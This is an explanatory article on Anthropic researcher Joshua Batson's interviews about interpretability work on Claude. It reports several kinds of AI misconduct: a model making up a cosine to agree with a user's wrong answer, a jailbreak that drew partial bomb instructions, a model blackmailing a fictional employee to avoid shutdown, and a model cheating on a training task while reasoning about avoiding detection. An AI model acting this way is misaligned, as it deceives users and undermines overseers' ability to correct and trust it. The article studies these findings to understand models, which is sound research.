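# Joshua Batson's interviews, podcasts and videos on how language models work inside

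## Who Batson is and how he introduces the inside of a language model

Joshua Batson is a mathematician on the interpretability team at Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude. Interpretability is the study of the internal steps a trained model takes to compute its answers. The field exists because the people who build a large language model cannot tell from its design why it gave one answer rather than another. Batson has a doctorate in mathematics from MIT. In Pushkin's *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), he said that he also spent seven years in computational biology, after his lab work ended because he forgot some bacteria in a fridge. He co-wrote the team's 2024 paper on the inner workings of Claude 3 Sonnet and is the corresponding author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, from March 2025.

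He has explained this work in public since 2024. In May of that year he spoke to the magazine WIRED, and on 31 May he was a guest on the podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check* (The New York Times, 2024). In March 2025 he gave press interviews about the new papers. Two longer podcast conversations came soon after. The first, on 30 May, was *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025) for Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The second was the Pushkin episode, for the show What's Your Problem?, on 12 June. Anthropic released a video with him in August 2025. On 31 August 2026 he gave a research talk, *Interpretability* (Batson, 2026), to a mathematical audience.

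### From words to numbers and back

Batson's plainest account of how a language model works is on Lawfare. Software turns each word of the input into a list of numbers. These lists go into a network of artificial neurons, small units of arithmetic. Each neuron takes some of the numbers, adds and multiplies them, applies a threshold and passes a new number on to other neurons. The network's final output is a list of scores, one for every word that could come next. If "Kevin" has the top score, the model writes "Kevin", and the process repeats with that word added to the text.

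Batson's account leaves out that real models work on tokens, which are often pieces of words, and that a chatbot usually picks at random among the high-scoring candidates instead of always taking the top one. It also skips attention, the part of the network that carries information from one word to another. These omissions don't change his main point that nothing in the box is secret. Every number sits on a chip in a data centre, and Anthropic can read all of them. On the New York Times podcast, he described opening the box and finding thousands of green lights flashing like crazy. Different inputs set off different lights, and nobody knows what the patterns mean.

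An activation is the number that a part of the model computes while it processes a text, so a bright light in Batson's picture is a neuron with a high activation. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the 2024 work that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers had first hoped that each neuron would have one meaning, such as code or cats, but that "just turned out to be wrong", Batson told the podcast's hosts. He compares asking what a single neuron means to trying to understand English by asking what the letter C means. The words in this comparison correspond to features, which are patterns of activations that stand for something recognisable, such as smallness or Serena Williams.

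### The search of 2024 and Golden Gate Claude

In October 2023 the team had found features in a toy model with a single layer. Whether the method would work on a model that people actually used was an open question, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, answered it for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. Batson was one of the authors. Their method, dictionary learning, takes the list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ at the middle layer of the model and tries to rebuild it from a stock of fixed patterns:

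$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is on (never below zero), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\mathbf{x}$, and penalises the total strength of the features. The penalty makes the result readable because the easiest way to keep it low is to leave nearly every feature at zero and describe each moment with a few.

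The researchers trained three such dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features on average were active on any one token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Batson later spoke of looking through "thirty million features", which is roughly the size of the largest dictionary but overstates how many features the researchers found. About 65% of its features never came on in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did. The Hard Fork hosts' figure of about 10 million is closer to that count.

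The dictionary didn't come with definitions, so the team worked out what each pattern stood for by reading the texts in the data that activated it most strongly. One pattern responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese or Greek, to a photograph of it, and to a description of driving from San Francisco to Marin that never named the bridge. Batson's favourites were more abstract, such as a pattern for inner conflict. The team found patterns for romantic breakups and political tensions near it, and he suspected that this closeness is why models are good at analogies.

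Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations of each of four features against the proposed label, and found that the labels fit strong activations well and weaker ones less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical forum post, points out that Anthropic's own grading rates the median text that activates the bridge feature as irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". The researchers reply, in effect, that large activations have the most influence on the output. That is reasonable, but "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" then describes only what the pattern does at full strength, which is a small part of the time it is on.

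Reading examples shows only that a pattern and a topic occur together. To find out whether the pattern affects the output, the team intervened in the running model by turning a feature up, down or off and checking whether the output changed as they had predicted. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Batson compared this to testing a nerve. You can tell someone to move an arm, but sending a small current through the nerve and watching the arm jerk shows that you have found the right nerve.

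A less famous intervention is arguably better evidence, because it worked in both directions. One feature responded to many kinds of mistake in computer code. When the researchers turned it up while Claude read correct code, Claude produced an error message for an error that did not exist. When they turned it far down on faulty code, Claude gave the output that the correct code would have produced. Both settings are well outside the range the feature reaches by itself, so these tests show more about what a feature can do than about what it normally does.

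Anthropic then let the public try the bridge version, called Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours. Anthropic stressed at the time that it had changed the model's activations directly, rather than using a hidden instruction to play a bridge or extra training. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Batson says it also named a file after the bridge when asked for a program to load one.

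One of the hosts brought up a stranger case, in which Golden Gate Claude placed the Rwandan genocide in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1937 and then marked its own statement as false. Batson explained that Claude writes one word at a time, reading the question and what it has written so far, and that the rest of the network, which was unaltered, reacted to the mistake. The team had set the bridge feature high enough that the model kept returning to the bridge, but low enough that it did not simply repeat the word.

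A year later, on the Pushkin show, he described the demo as a model that was "always twenty percent" thinking about the bridge. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's setting of ten times the maximum, so it is best read as a loose description. By then he was also using the demo as shorthand for interventions in general, and described turning other features off as doing an "anti golden gate bridge" on them.

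He was also hopeful about monitoring in 2024. He said that if Claude is writing a scam email, the scam-email feature will be on no matter how the user tricked the model into it, and a monitor can stop the answer. The paper supports this less than anything else he said on the programme. The researchers could show that when a feature was strongly active, its topic was present. But a monitor needs the feature to come on whenever the topic is present, and they had much more trouble measuring how reliably that happens.

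Anthropic estimated that completing the dictionary by finding every feature with this method would take far more computing power than training the model had. Batson called scaling it up that far "completely insane". He hoped it would be enough to improve the methods and study the neighbourhoods of the model that matter most, such as those to do with keeping secrets.

### Circuits, and a stand-in for the model

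The team needed circuits, as well as a list of features, to show how the model uses those features. Circuits are chains of features that feed into one another and lead from the input to an output. In Batson's example, the feature for thimbles can turn on the feature for smallness, which can then turn on features for other tiny things, such as atoms.

Anthropic published its method for finding such chains, circuit tracing, in March 2025. Emmanuel Ameisen was the lead author of that paper, according to Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*. The method maps, for one prompt at a time, which features led to other features and to the next word. The researchers first train a more readable replacement model, which imitates parts of the original using features in place of neurons, and trace the connections there rather than in Claude itself.

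The team traces backwards from a word in the output. In one case, Claude began to give instructions for a bomb and then broke off with "however". The team traced that word back to a refusal feature, then to a feature for harmful requests, and then to one for explosives and other dangerous devices. Such a map is only a hypothesis about Claude, since the stand-in may reach the same word by a different route. The team therefore tests it by intervening on the mapped features in the original model, as it did with the rhyming couplet, the example Batson gives most often. In 2025 the method handled prompts of about a hundred words.

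### The analogies

Batson told Frazier and colleagues that he relies on analogies because the details of "tensor arithmetic" would not mean much to listeners. Most of his analogies come from living things, and they convey well why the problem is hard, but convey less well what is peculiar to software.

The comparison he uses most is growth. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas a language model grows like a plant on a trellis. The data are the soil, the architecture is the trellis and the training is the light. His point is that no one wrote the behaviour down, so it can't be looked up in the code. The comparison understates how much control Anthropic has over the data. Batson himself has described how the company adds training conversations in which the assistant cuts itself off mid-sentence, so that Claude will learn to abandon a harmful answer. Anthropic intended that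 behaviour, but the mechanism that produces it developed during training without being designed.

The horse comparison illustrates a similar point about use. When the horse stops, the rider does not know why, and if the rider asks, it whinnies. Claude has nearly the opposite problem, because it answers fluently but may be wrong, which is why Batson separates interpretability from explainability. Nobody can rerun the moment when the horse stopped, but Anthropic can copy a model exactly, rerun it on the same input and change one fact to see whether the outcome changes. Batson himself cites this as an advantage AI models have over human judges.

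Batson uses willow bark to show why understanding is useful. Chewing it relieves a headache, but once chemists knew which compound was responsible, they could make that compound without the tree, and make related drugs too. On Hard Fork, the hosts had asked why people couldn't just use language models without understanding them, as they do Tylenol, and he answered that Tylenol can kill people. The willow bark analogy is weak because it assumes a single active ingredient. By Batson's own account, a model's abilities are spread out and heavily duplicated, so there may often be no single part to isolate.

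Comparing the team's tools to a microscope suggests a more direct view of the model than the other comparisons do. A microscope enlarges what is on the slide. The 2024 dictionary was itself a trained model, its makers chose how many features it would have, and it left out part of the activity. Circuit tracing is one step less direct, because the researchers look at a replacement for the model. The resulting pictures may still be accurate, but researchers need an intervention to confirm that, since a more detailed picture could be wrong too.

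Batson said the 2025 paper has "biology" in its title because "that's what it feels like to do this work". He was contrasting the work with physics and mathematics, where people hope for a short law that covers everything. Evolution produces things that are ad hoc and redundant, and he finds the same in language models, which still get the job done when random parts are knocked out. He gave the example of a man who had lived an unremarkable life, though a scan showed mostly fluid where the inside of his brain should be. Batson concludes that good explanations of a model will often be complicated, as they are for the immune system. Training differs from evolution, though, because it has a stated target that engineers can change. Researchers can also read every quantity in a model, which no biologist can do with a cell. Batson doesn't treat the contrast with physics as permanent. In the 2026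 talk he compared untrained networks to physical systems, and said that the field still lacks a strong theory of how the biological kind of structure arises.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

The spelling comparison rests on the empirical claim that meaning lies in combinations of neurons and seldom in single ones. Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this claim in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that the field, himself included, misread its founding evidence. The best-known piece of that evidence was a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (newsroomamerica.com, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with him about the essay, Cammarata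 now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

The median neuron in the one-layer model of 2023, which Batson also worked on, scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. If he is right, the neurons in such a model are much more like words than letters.

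The essay describes itself as a working hypothesis, and other researchers have been somewhat cautious about it. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Newsroomamerica.com also reports a reply from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

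In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the technical case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reporting that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Sparse means that few of them matter at any moment. A model that kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts they studied predicted text almost as well as before, with a loss only 2.9% higher. But inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this result comes from one model. The same post reports tests of 23 open models, each allowed the same increase in loss, in which larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increases. The largest Gemma 3 still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so there is more to interpret even if each neuron is easy to read.

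Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons in Claude in 2024. For 82% of the features they checked in their smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, and a random sample of neurons was clearly harder to interpret than a random sample of features. Cammarata would answer that the tools of the time made neurons look harder to interpret than they are, and he may be right. But his published audits are of open models, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether the result carries over to models whose design is secret. The 2024 interventions don't depend on this, since turning up the bridge pattern changed Claude's answers whether or not a single neuron could have done the same.

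## March 2025: what he told reporters about planning, concepts and false answers

On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers together. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from the previous October. Batson explained the results to reporters, and a few weeks later he went through them at more length in a talk to a Stanford class, which had the same title as the second paper. He opened the talk with the common statements that language models only match patterns from their training examples, use only shallow rules of thumb, and work one word at a time. He placed these somewhere between myths, outdated claims, and things that are true in a sense that misses the point.

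### The rhyming couplet

Batson used a poem to argue against the "one word at a time" view. The researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to both make sense and rhyme, and a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no word does both.

Even so, Batson expected Claude to write rhymes without planning ahead. He told Pushkin that he had pictured parallel processes combining their results, much as they do when Claude adds two numbers, with one favoring sense and another favoring rhyme at the very end. "I was completely wrong about what was going on", he said, and he credited a colleague with the discovery. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says that the team had set out to show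 that the model didn't plan. In March, though, Batson had told VentureBeat that before the research he would have guessed that the model thinks ahead in various contexts. Both accounts can be true if he expected planning in general but not in a couplet from one of Anthropic's weaker models.

The team's map of the couplet begins at the word "it", which ends the first line. Features for words that rhyme with "it" or "eet" become active there. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features appear to be the ordinary ones for those words rather than ones specific to planning. The "rabbit" features then feed into features for comparisons, which make "like" more probable after "His hunger was". At the end of the line, they feed into features that make the word "rabbit" itself more probable.

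To check the map, the researchers intervened in Claude at the line break. With "rabbit" switched off, Claude continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit". The comparison "like a starving rabbit" was gone, so the target word had been shaping the middle of the line as well as its end. When they instead suppressed the rhyme features and let Claude finish "like a starving", the most likely ending was "jaguar". Perrigo reported this result for TIME in *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*.

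They also switched off both rhymes and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, trying one position after another. This worked only at the line break. It is probably the most convincing of the tests, because if the "green" feature simply made Claude more inclined to say "green", adding it close to the last word should have worked at least as well.

Batson's retelling makes "rabbit" sound more settled than it was. The published couplet comes from taking the most probable word at every step. The researchers also had Claude write the whole second line 500 times under each condition, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the most common last words:

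| Change at the line break | Last word of the new line |
|---|---|
| None | "habit" 34%, "it" 34%, "rabbit" 22% |
| "Rabbit" off | "it" 44%, "habit" 26%, "rabbit" 2% |
| "Rabbit" and "habit" off, "green" in | "green" 73%, "sheen" 3%, "red" 2% |

Turning "rabbit" off nearly eliminates the word, as the map predicts. But in these samples "habit" also becomes a little rarer, while lines ending in "it", such as "so with his beak, he quickly nabbed it", become more common. The "green" result is much larger. Claude gave up the rhyme and wrote lines that led up to the new word, such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".

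Lindsey and colleagues looked at other poems to check that the one couplet wasn't a fluke, and found features for a planned word in about half of them. In the other half, they can't tell whether Claude didn't plan or the replacement model had no feature for the planned word. They also imposed "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. (One of the lines they print among the successes ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.) The "about half" is a loose estimate, but it is closer to how often Claude plans a word by itself, because the 70% measures how often it follows a word imposed on it.

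Claude still writes one word at a time by predicting the next word. But the experiment showed that its choice of "like" depended partly on a word that was still four places away, and not only on what would sound right next.

Training a model to predict the next word even encourages it to look beyond that word. One of the paper's researchers gave a smaller example in a forum discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it already needs some information about the word that follows. So "autocomplete" accurately describes what these models output and how their initial training works, but what comes after the next word can still affect which word they choose.

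It is much less clear how far ahead models plan in other kinds of text. Batson told VentureBeat that planning is "probably happening all over the place". He was more careful with Pushkin, calling the couplet a "tiny, kind of silly" example and saying he really wanted to know how a model makes the hard early decisions when it writes a whole code base. Rhyme is about the easiest place to find a plan, because the form fixes where the target word goes and leaves few candidates for it. The couplet shows that a fairly small model can aim at a word seven words ahead, but not whether models plan across thousands of words.

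### The opposite of "small"

Batson asked his Stanford audience whether there is a French Claude and a Chinese Claude inside Claude. If models only matched patterns in their training text, the same question in French and Chinese should have little in common inside the model, since the two versions share no words. The team asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and compared the maps.

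In all three, features for smallness and for oppositeness led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the quotation's language and selected "large", "grand" or the Chinese word. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in the trimmed map of every prompt.

The interventions are better evidence than the counts. The researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. Claude then answered "little" in English and gave words for "tiny" in French and Chinese. Replacing the features for smallness with ones for heat produced "cold" in each language, and replacing only the language features made Claude answer an English question in Chinese. If the model had stored three separate sentences, a part taken from the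 English one would not work in the other two. The synonym swap did require making the new features unnaturally strong. It began to work at about four times their usual strength in every language, and the researchers used six times.

To test whether this holds for more than one adjective, the team compared features across translated paragraphs on many topics. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends, where the model handles the words of a particular language. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The gap between the models was largest for languages that don't share an alphabet, such as English and Chinese.

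The shared features for largeness often have stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the default output. So Anthropic oversimplifies a bit when its summary describes a "universal" language of thought. The researchers' maps are also incomplete, since the step from "opposite" to "large" seems to run through attention, which circuit tracing doesn't explain.

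### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A second test of memorisation uses only English. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", with 98% probability. It might have memorised the sentence in training, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to see whether Claude uses that step.

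The map contains a group of Texas features, including one for the state's politics and courts and one for phrases such as "everything's bigger in Texas". Dallas turns them on. Together with features that push for the name of a capital, they raise the probability of "Austin". The researchers then swapped the Texas features for those of other places while leaving the question alone. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these answers:

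| Features put in place of Texas | Claude's top answer | Strength of the new features |
|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento, 97% | 2× |
| Georgia | Atlanta, 78% | 2× |
| British Columbia | Victoria, 92% | 8× |
| China | Beijing, 66% | 8× |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople, 93% | 8× |

It is hard to see how a stored sentence about Dallas could yield Constantinople. Claude has still memorised the facts, but it also combines them. Places that aren't American states needed four times the force, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

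But the Dallas map also has a direct link from Dallas to "Austin" that skips Texas. Lindsey and colleagues say that two-step reasoning coexists with this shortcut, whereas Anthropic's summary presents the answer as combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". A member of the Stanford audience asked whether the result might just reflect words that often occur together. Batson replied that Houston also occurs with Dallas, and Claude doesn't say Houston. But he conceded that some of the links in the map are weak, and that if you ask for "the capital of Dallas", which makes no sense, Claude still says Austin. The swaps therefore show that the Texas step can control the answer, but they don't measure how much of the ordinary 98% depends on it.

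Batson's medical example has the same structure, but its middle step is less familiar. The prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asks for one other symptom to check. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never names it. When the team suppressed them, Claude suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts. Features for that diagnosis had also been active in the original run.

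### Why Claude makes things up

In its initial training, a model always has to produce a guess. When a prompt has no chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although the researchers invented Batkin. Later training turns the model into an assistant that should admit when it doesn't have the answer. Batson called this a big switch to try to make, and the team wanted to see how the model does it.

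He describes the result as a default "I don't know" that a sense of familiarity can turn off. When Claude is in a chat, features tied to its Assistant character switch on a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features, while a familiar one, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, turns on "known answer" features that suppress the refusal and allow Claude to answer "basketball".

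In a test of this account, Claude was asked to name a paper by Josh Batson. It declined, and its "known answer" features were off. With those features turned up to five times their reference level, Claude said that he had written several papers but that it couldn't name one with confidence. At fifteen times, it called him an American author and said one of his most famous works was "The Batson Principle", about ethical decisions in business. No such work exists, though Batson told the Stanford class that he hopes to invent the principle one day.

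That demonstration is clear, but the researchers forced the error. To study a natural one, they asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy hadn't written. The "known answer" features were weakly active without intervention, and when the team suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude's familiarity with the name was enough to make it answer, even though it couldn't supply a correct title.

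Batson suspects that timing is part of the problem. The network has to decide whether to answer while it is still looking for the answer, all within a fixed number of layers. If someone then asks whether it is sure, Claude tends to back down, because the name and the title are now both in the text and it can compare them from the first layer. This would explain why letting a model check its work helps, but he was reasoning from the architecture, and the team didn't test the idea directly.

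Some results fit the account less well. Turning up the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan did not make Claude refuse, although the map suggests it should have helped. Most of the successful interventions needed strengths far above anything in normal use, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also leave open whether Claude has any real measure of its own knowledge or just guesses from how familiar a name is. The circuit concerns short questions about named people, and Batson pointed out that in a long answer it can be hard to say which word was false.

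Competing mechanisms also explain why Claude got partway into the bomb answer before its "however". Its tendency to continue a fluent sentence was at first stronger than its recognition of harm. Batson told Pushkin that this jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into an answer it should refuse) convinced the team to add considerably more of the training that teaches Claude to stop midway through an answer.

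### How much the team could see

In March, Batson said the team could see perhaps "a few percent" of the model's activity. Lindsey and colleagues say that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. At Stanford, Batson gave a higher figure, about 40%, but for the lower standard of seeing "some non-trivial part" of what was going on.

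The work was also slow. Batson said it took a researcher about a minute to start a trace, but Anthropic says that understanding the resulting circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, noted that nobody knew how to extend this to much longer texts. Researchers therefore could not use the method to study planning in long pieces of work, where planning would matter most.

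Attention is probably the most serious gap. The replacement model copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. A student asked why Claude follows one strategy rather than another, such as doing a sum or working back from a hint. Batson said that attention may well determine the choice, and that in this case "we would be totally blind to what's going on here". The maps can show Claude carrying out a strategy without showing how it was selected.

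They also don't show how training produced any of these structures, such as a default refusal or a habit of choosing rhymes early. Batson told VentureBeat, "The work has really just begun", but he predicted to Kahn that within a year or two people would know more about how models think than about how humans think.

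## May to August 2025: why a model's account of itself can mislead

In his longer conversations in mid-2025, Batson repeatedly discussed an awkward result from the March papers, that Claude can answer a question correctly and then wrongly describe how it did so. On Lawfare, he first distinguished interpretability from explainability. Interpretability, as he uses the word, accounts for the actual process step by step. Explainability means giving people an account that makes sense to them, which needn't match the process.

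Batson told Frazier and colleagues that people want explanations that make sense to them, while interpretability researchers want ones that are mechanically correct. His example is Serena Williams missing a shot. A commentator might say that she was distracted, or that she had an injury last week. An interpretation would describe where she stepped, how her knee moved and how low she swung, and would include that some muscle fibres contracted too slowly because they were short of glucose, as she hadn't eaten.

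The two can agree. If the injury really did weaken her knee, it belongs in both accounts. The trouble is that the commentator would sound just as convincing with the wrong reason, and viewers have no way to check. (Many researchers use the two words interchangeably, so this is Batson's distinction more than the field's.)

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When the team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. According to Batson, Claude "did nothing of the sort" when it worked out the answer.

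He explained the real method on the Pushkin show. Three paths run through the network at the same time. One handles only the last digits, like a memorised addition table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Another estimates that about 40 plus about 60 is a bit less than 100. A third, much cruder path puts the sum somewhere between 50 and 150.

None of these paths is enough alone. The last digit leaves 85, 95 and 105 possible, and the estimate can't distinguish 94 from 95. But any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so combining the last digit with an estimate in the nineties leaves only 95. Fast Company Middle East describes this as combining the probabilities of various answers.

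The model also uses its addition table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Batson searched the training data for other places where the "6 plus 9" feature was active, and the examples baffled him until he asked Claude what they were. Strad, who wrote up Anthropic's August video for the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one of the team's examples: the same feature is active when the model works out the year of volume 6 of a work first published in 1959. If the model had merely memorised "36 + 59 = 95", there would be no reason to expect part of that calculation to be reused for publication dates.

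Batson traces the wrong description to how the model is trained. A text may mention something that happened in 1971 and then something else "17 years later", and the model has to predict 1988 immediately, without writing out the sum. Any quick method that gets the right number will do. Describing addition is a separate skill, which the model learns from people explaining how they carry the one. Nothing in this training rewards the model for making its description match its method.

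Jacob Goldstein, who hosts the Pushkin show, said that Claude had lied. Batson thought of it as "less malicious than lying". He thought Claude didn't know how it had added the numbers, so it confabulated, giving a plausible account without access to the real cause. He said people do this all the time. Goldstein asked whether this happened because companies train models to tell us what we want to hear. Batson said no, it happens because they train models to simulate human text, and predicting what a person would write is different from knowing what it took to come up with it.

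The experiment shows that Claude's description of how it added differs from the method it used. It doesn't show that Claude had no access to that method, as "confabulated" implies. Calling the description a lie would assume even more, because Claude would have to represent the true method and avoid mentioning it. Nobody has found a sign of that in the addition case.

### When the user suggests the answer

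Claude's explanation about carrying the one came after the answer, so it couldn't affect the sum. Models also write out reasoning before they answer, and users often read this as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Faithfulness is the degree to which this reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined faithfulness with variations on one small problem.

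They first asked Claude to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. The map showed Claude working out the root, 0.8, as it claimed. They then replaced the root with the cosine of 23423, which Claude can't compute in its head. Claude gave a value anyway and said it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. Batson told reporters that the team's techniques showed "no evidence at all" of the calculation. Kahn's article for Fortune (2025) applies this remark to an easy question, but Anthropic's own summary uses the same words about the cosine. The phrase is a little stronger than the method justifies, since the team could see only a small part of the model's activity.

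The most revealing version adds a hint. The user says that they worked the cosine problem out by hand and got 4, but want to be sure. Claude now writes that the cosine is about 0.8, that 5 times 0.8 is 4, and that the user is therefore right. According to the map, the 0.8 came from the hint. Features for the suggested 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5, and 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. With the angle in radians, the correct working is:

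$$5\cos(23423) \approx 5 \times 0.755 \approx 3.78, \qquad \lfloor 3.78 \rfloor = 3$$

The user's answer was wrong, and Claude made up a cosine that would produce it. Asking Claude to show its work doesn't protect the user here, because every step after the made-up cosine is correct.

"Confabulation" fits this case less well than it fits the addition. The hint is visible and the circuit uses it, but the written working leaves it out. In IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, a researcher at the company called this motivated reasoning, and Kahn wrote that Claude was lying to please the user. Anthropic's researchers gave a more ordinary explanation in the August video. When somebody in a written conversation suggests an answer, it is often correct, and assuming so helps a model that is learning to predict text. The habit becomes harmful when the model is used as an assistant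 and a user asks it to check something. The map is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't rule out that later training to be agreeable made the habit worse.

As a possible remedy, Batson suggested to Goldstein that researchers could take the cases where they have found the real method and train the model to report that method when asked how it reached its answer. But he said the first goal is to see where the model's account differs from what it did. If you ask a model whether its explanation was honest, you get another statement that needs checking, and "at some point you have to block the recursion". He does this by looking inside the model and intervening.

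He also thinks this can be useful long before anyone understands a whole model. Computing an answer, making one up and working back from a hint look different inside the model, even when all three produce the same number. He hopes to answer other broad questions in the same way, such as what goal a model is pursuing or who it takes the user to be. That hope is reasonable, as long as interventions in Claude itself confirm what the maps suggest.

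### The August video

On 15 August Anthropic released an hour-long conversation called *Interpretability: Understanding how AI models think*. Stuart Ritchie hosted Batson, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, a former neuroscientist and the "Biology" paper's lead author. Written summaries of the video don't reliably record who said what, so its claims are best taken as the team's shared position.

Strad reports that the researchers compared next-word training to evolution. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet people also want wealth and good looks. Similarly, a model predicts the next word in a complicated text better if it works out the context, the writer's intent and the style, so these become goals along the way. The comparison is also uncomfortable, because people's goals sometimes work against reproduction, as contraception shows.

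The researchers described some odd findings, including a feature in Claude that responds to gushing compliments. In stories with several people, Claude sometimes keeps track of them by number, as the first person, the second person and so on. The researchers put the success rate of their "microscope" at about 20%, close to their estimate in March.

Ritchie's guests said that models think, in the sense that they combine information over several steps and can reach surprising conclusions. They were more hesitant to say that models think like humans. A model trained on human dialogue will sound like a person, but the mechanism that produces its words is very different. *Decoding AI Minds*, a short summary of the video, gives the example of "carry the one", a familiar phrase that can lead users to assume, wrongly, that the model used the familiar method.

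The main worry in the video is therefore about trust. A model may have a "Plan A" that works well on ordinary tasks, and people come to rely on it. On a strange or difficult task, it may switch to a "Plan B", an unintended strategy it picked up in training. Its tone may stay the same. By then, people who have seen hundreds of good answers will be skimming its output, perhaps thousands of lines of code at a time.

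The cosine problem is a small, well-documented case of such a switch. Claude calculates when it can and guesses or works backwards when it can't, but the written steps look equally orderly. The video also mentions a more dramatic experiment by another team at Anthropic, in which a model tried to blackmail an employee of a fictional company to prevent the company from shutting it off. The experiment shows that a model can act very badly in an unusual situation. Because it tested only behaviour, it doesn't show what happened inside the model, or that the tools used by Batson's team would have given a warning.

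In 2026 Anthropic described natural language autoencoders, a method that turns a model's activations into readable text. The method suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview believed they were being tested more often than they said so. In one case where Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the decoded text was about how to avoid detection. This is much nearer to what Goldstein meant by lying than the addition example is. But a trained model also produces the decoded text, so researchers have to check it as they would check Claude's own explanations.

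### AI in court

Frazier, who teaches law, pointed out that the law has the same problem with people. Courts treat a judge's written reasons as the real ones, but the decision may come from a dislike of Texans or from hunger. Batson agreed, saying that a hungry judge may give a longer sentence but won't give hunger as a reason. (The best-known study behind this example, on parole hearings in Israel, is disputed, partly because the order of the cases wasn't random.) An AI's written reasons can be as plausible as a person's and have as little to do with its decision.

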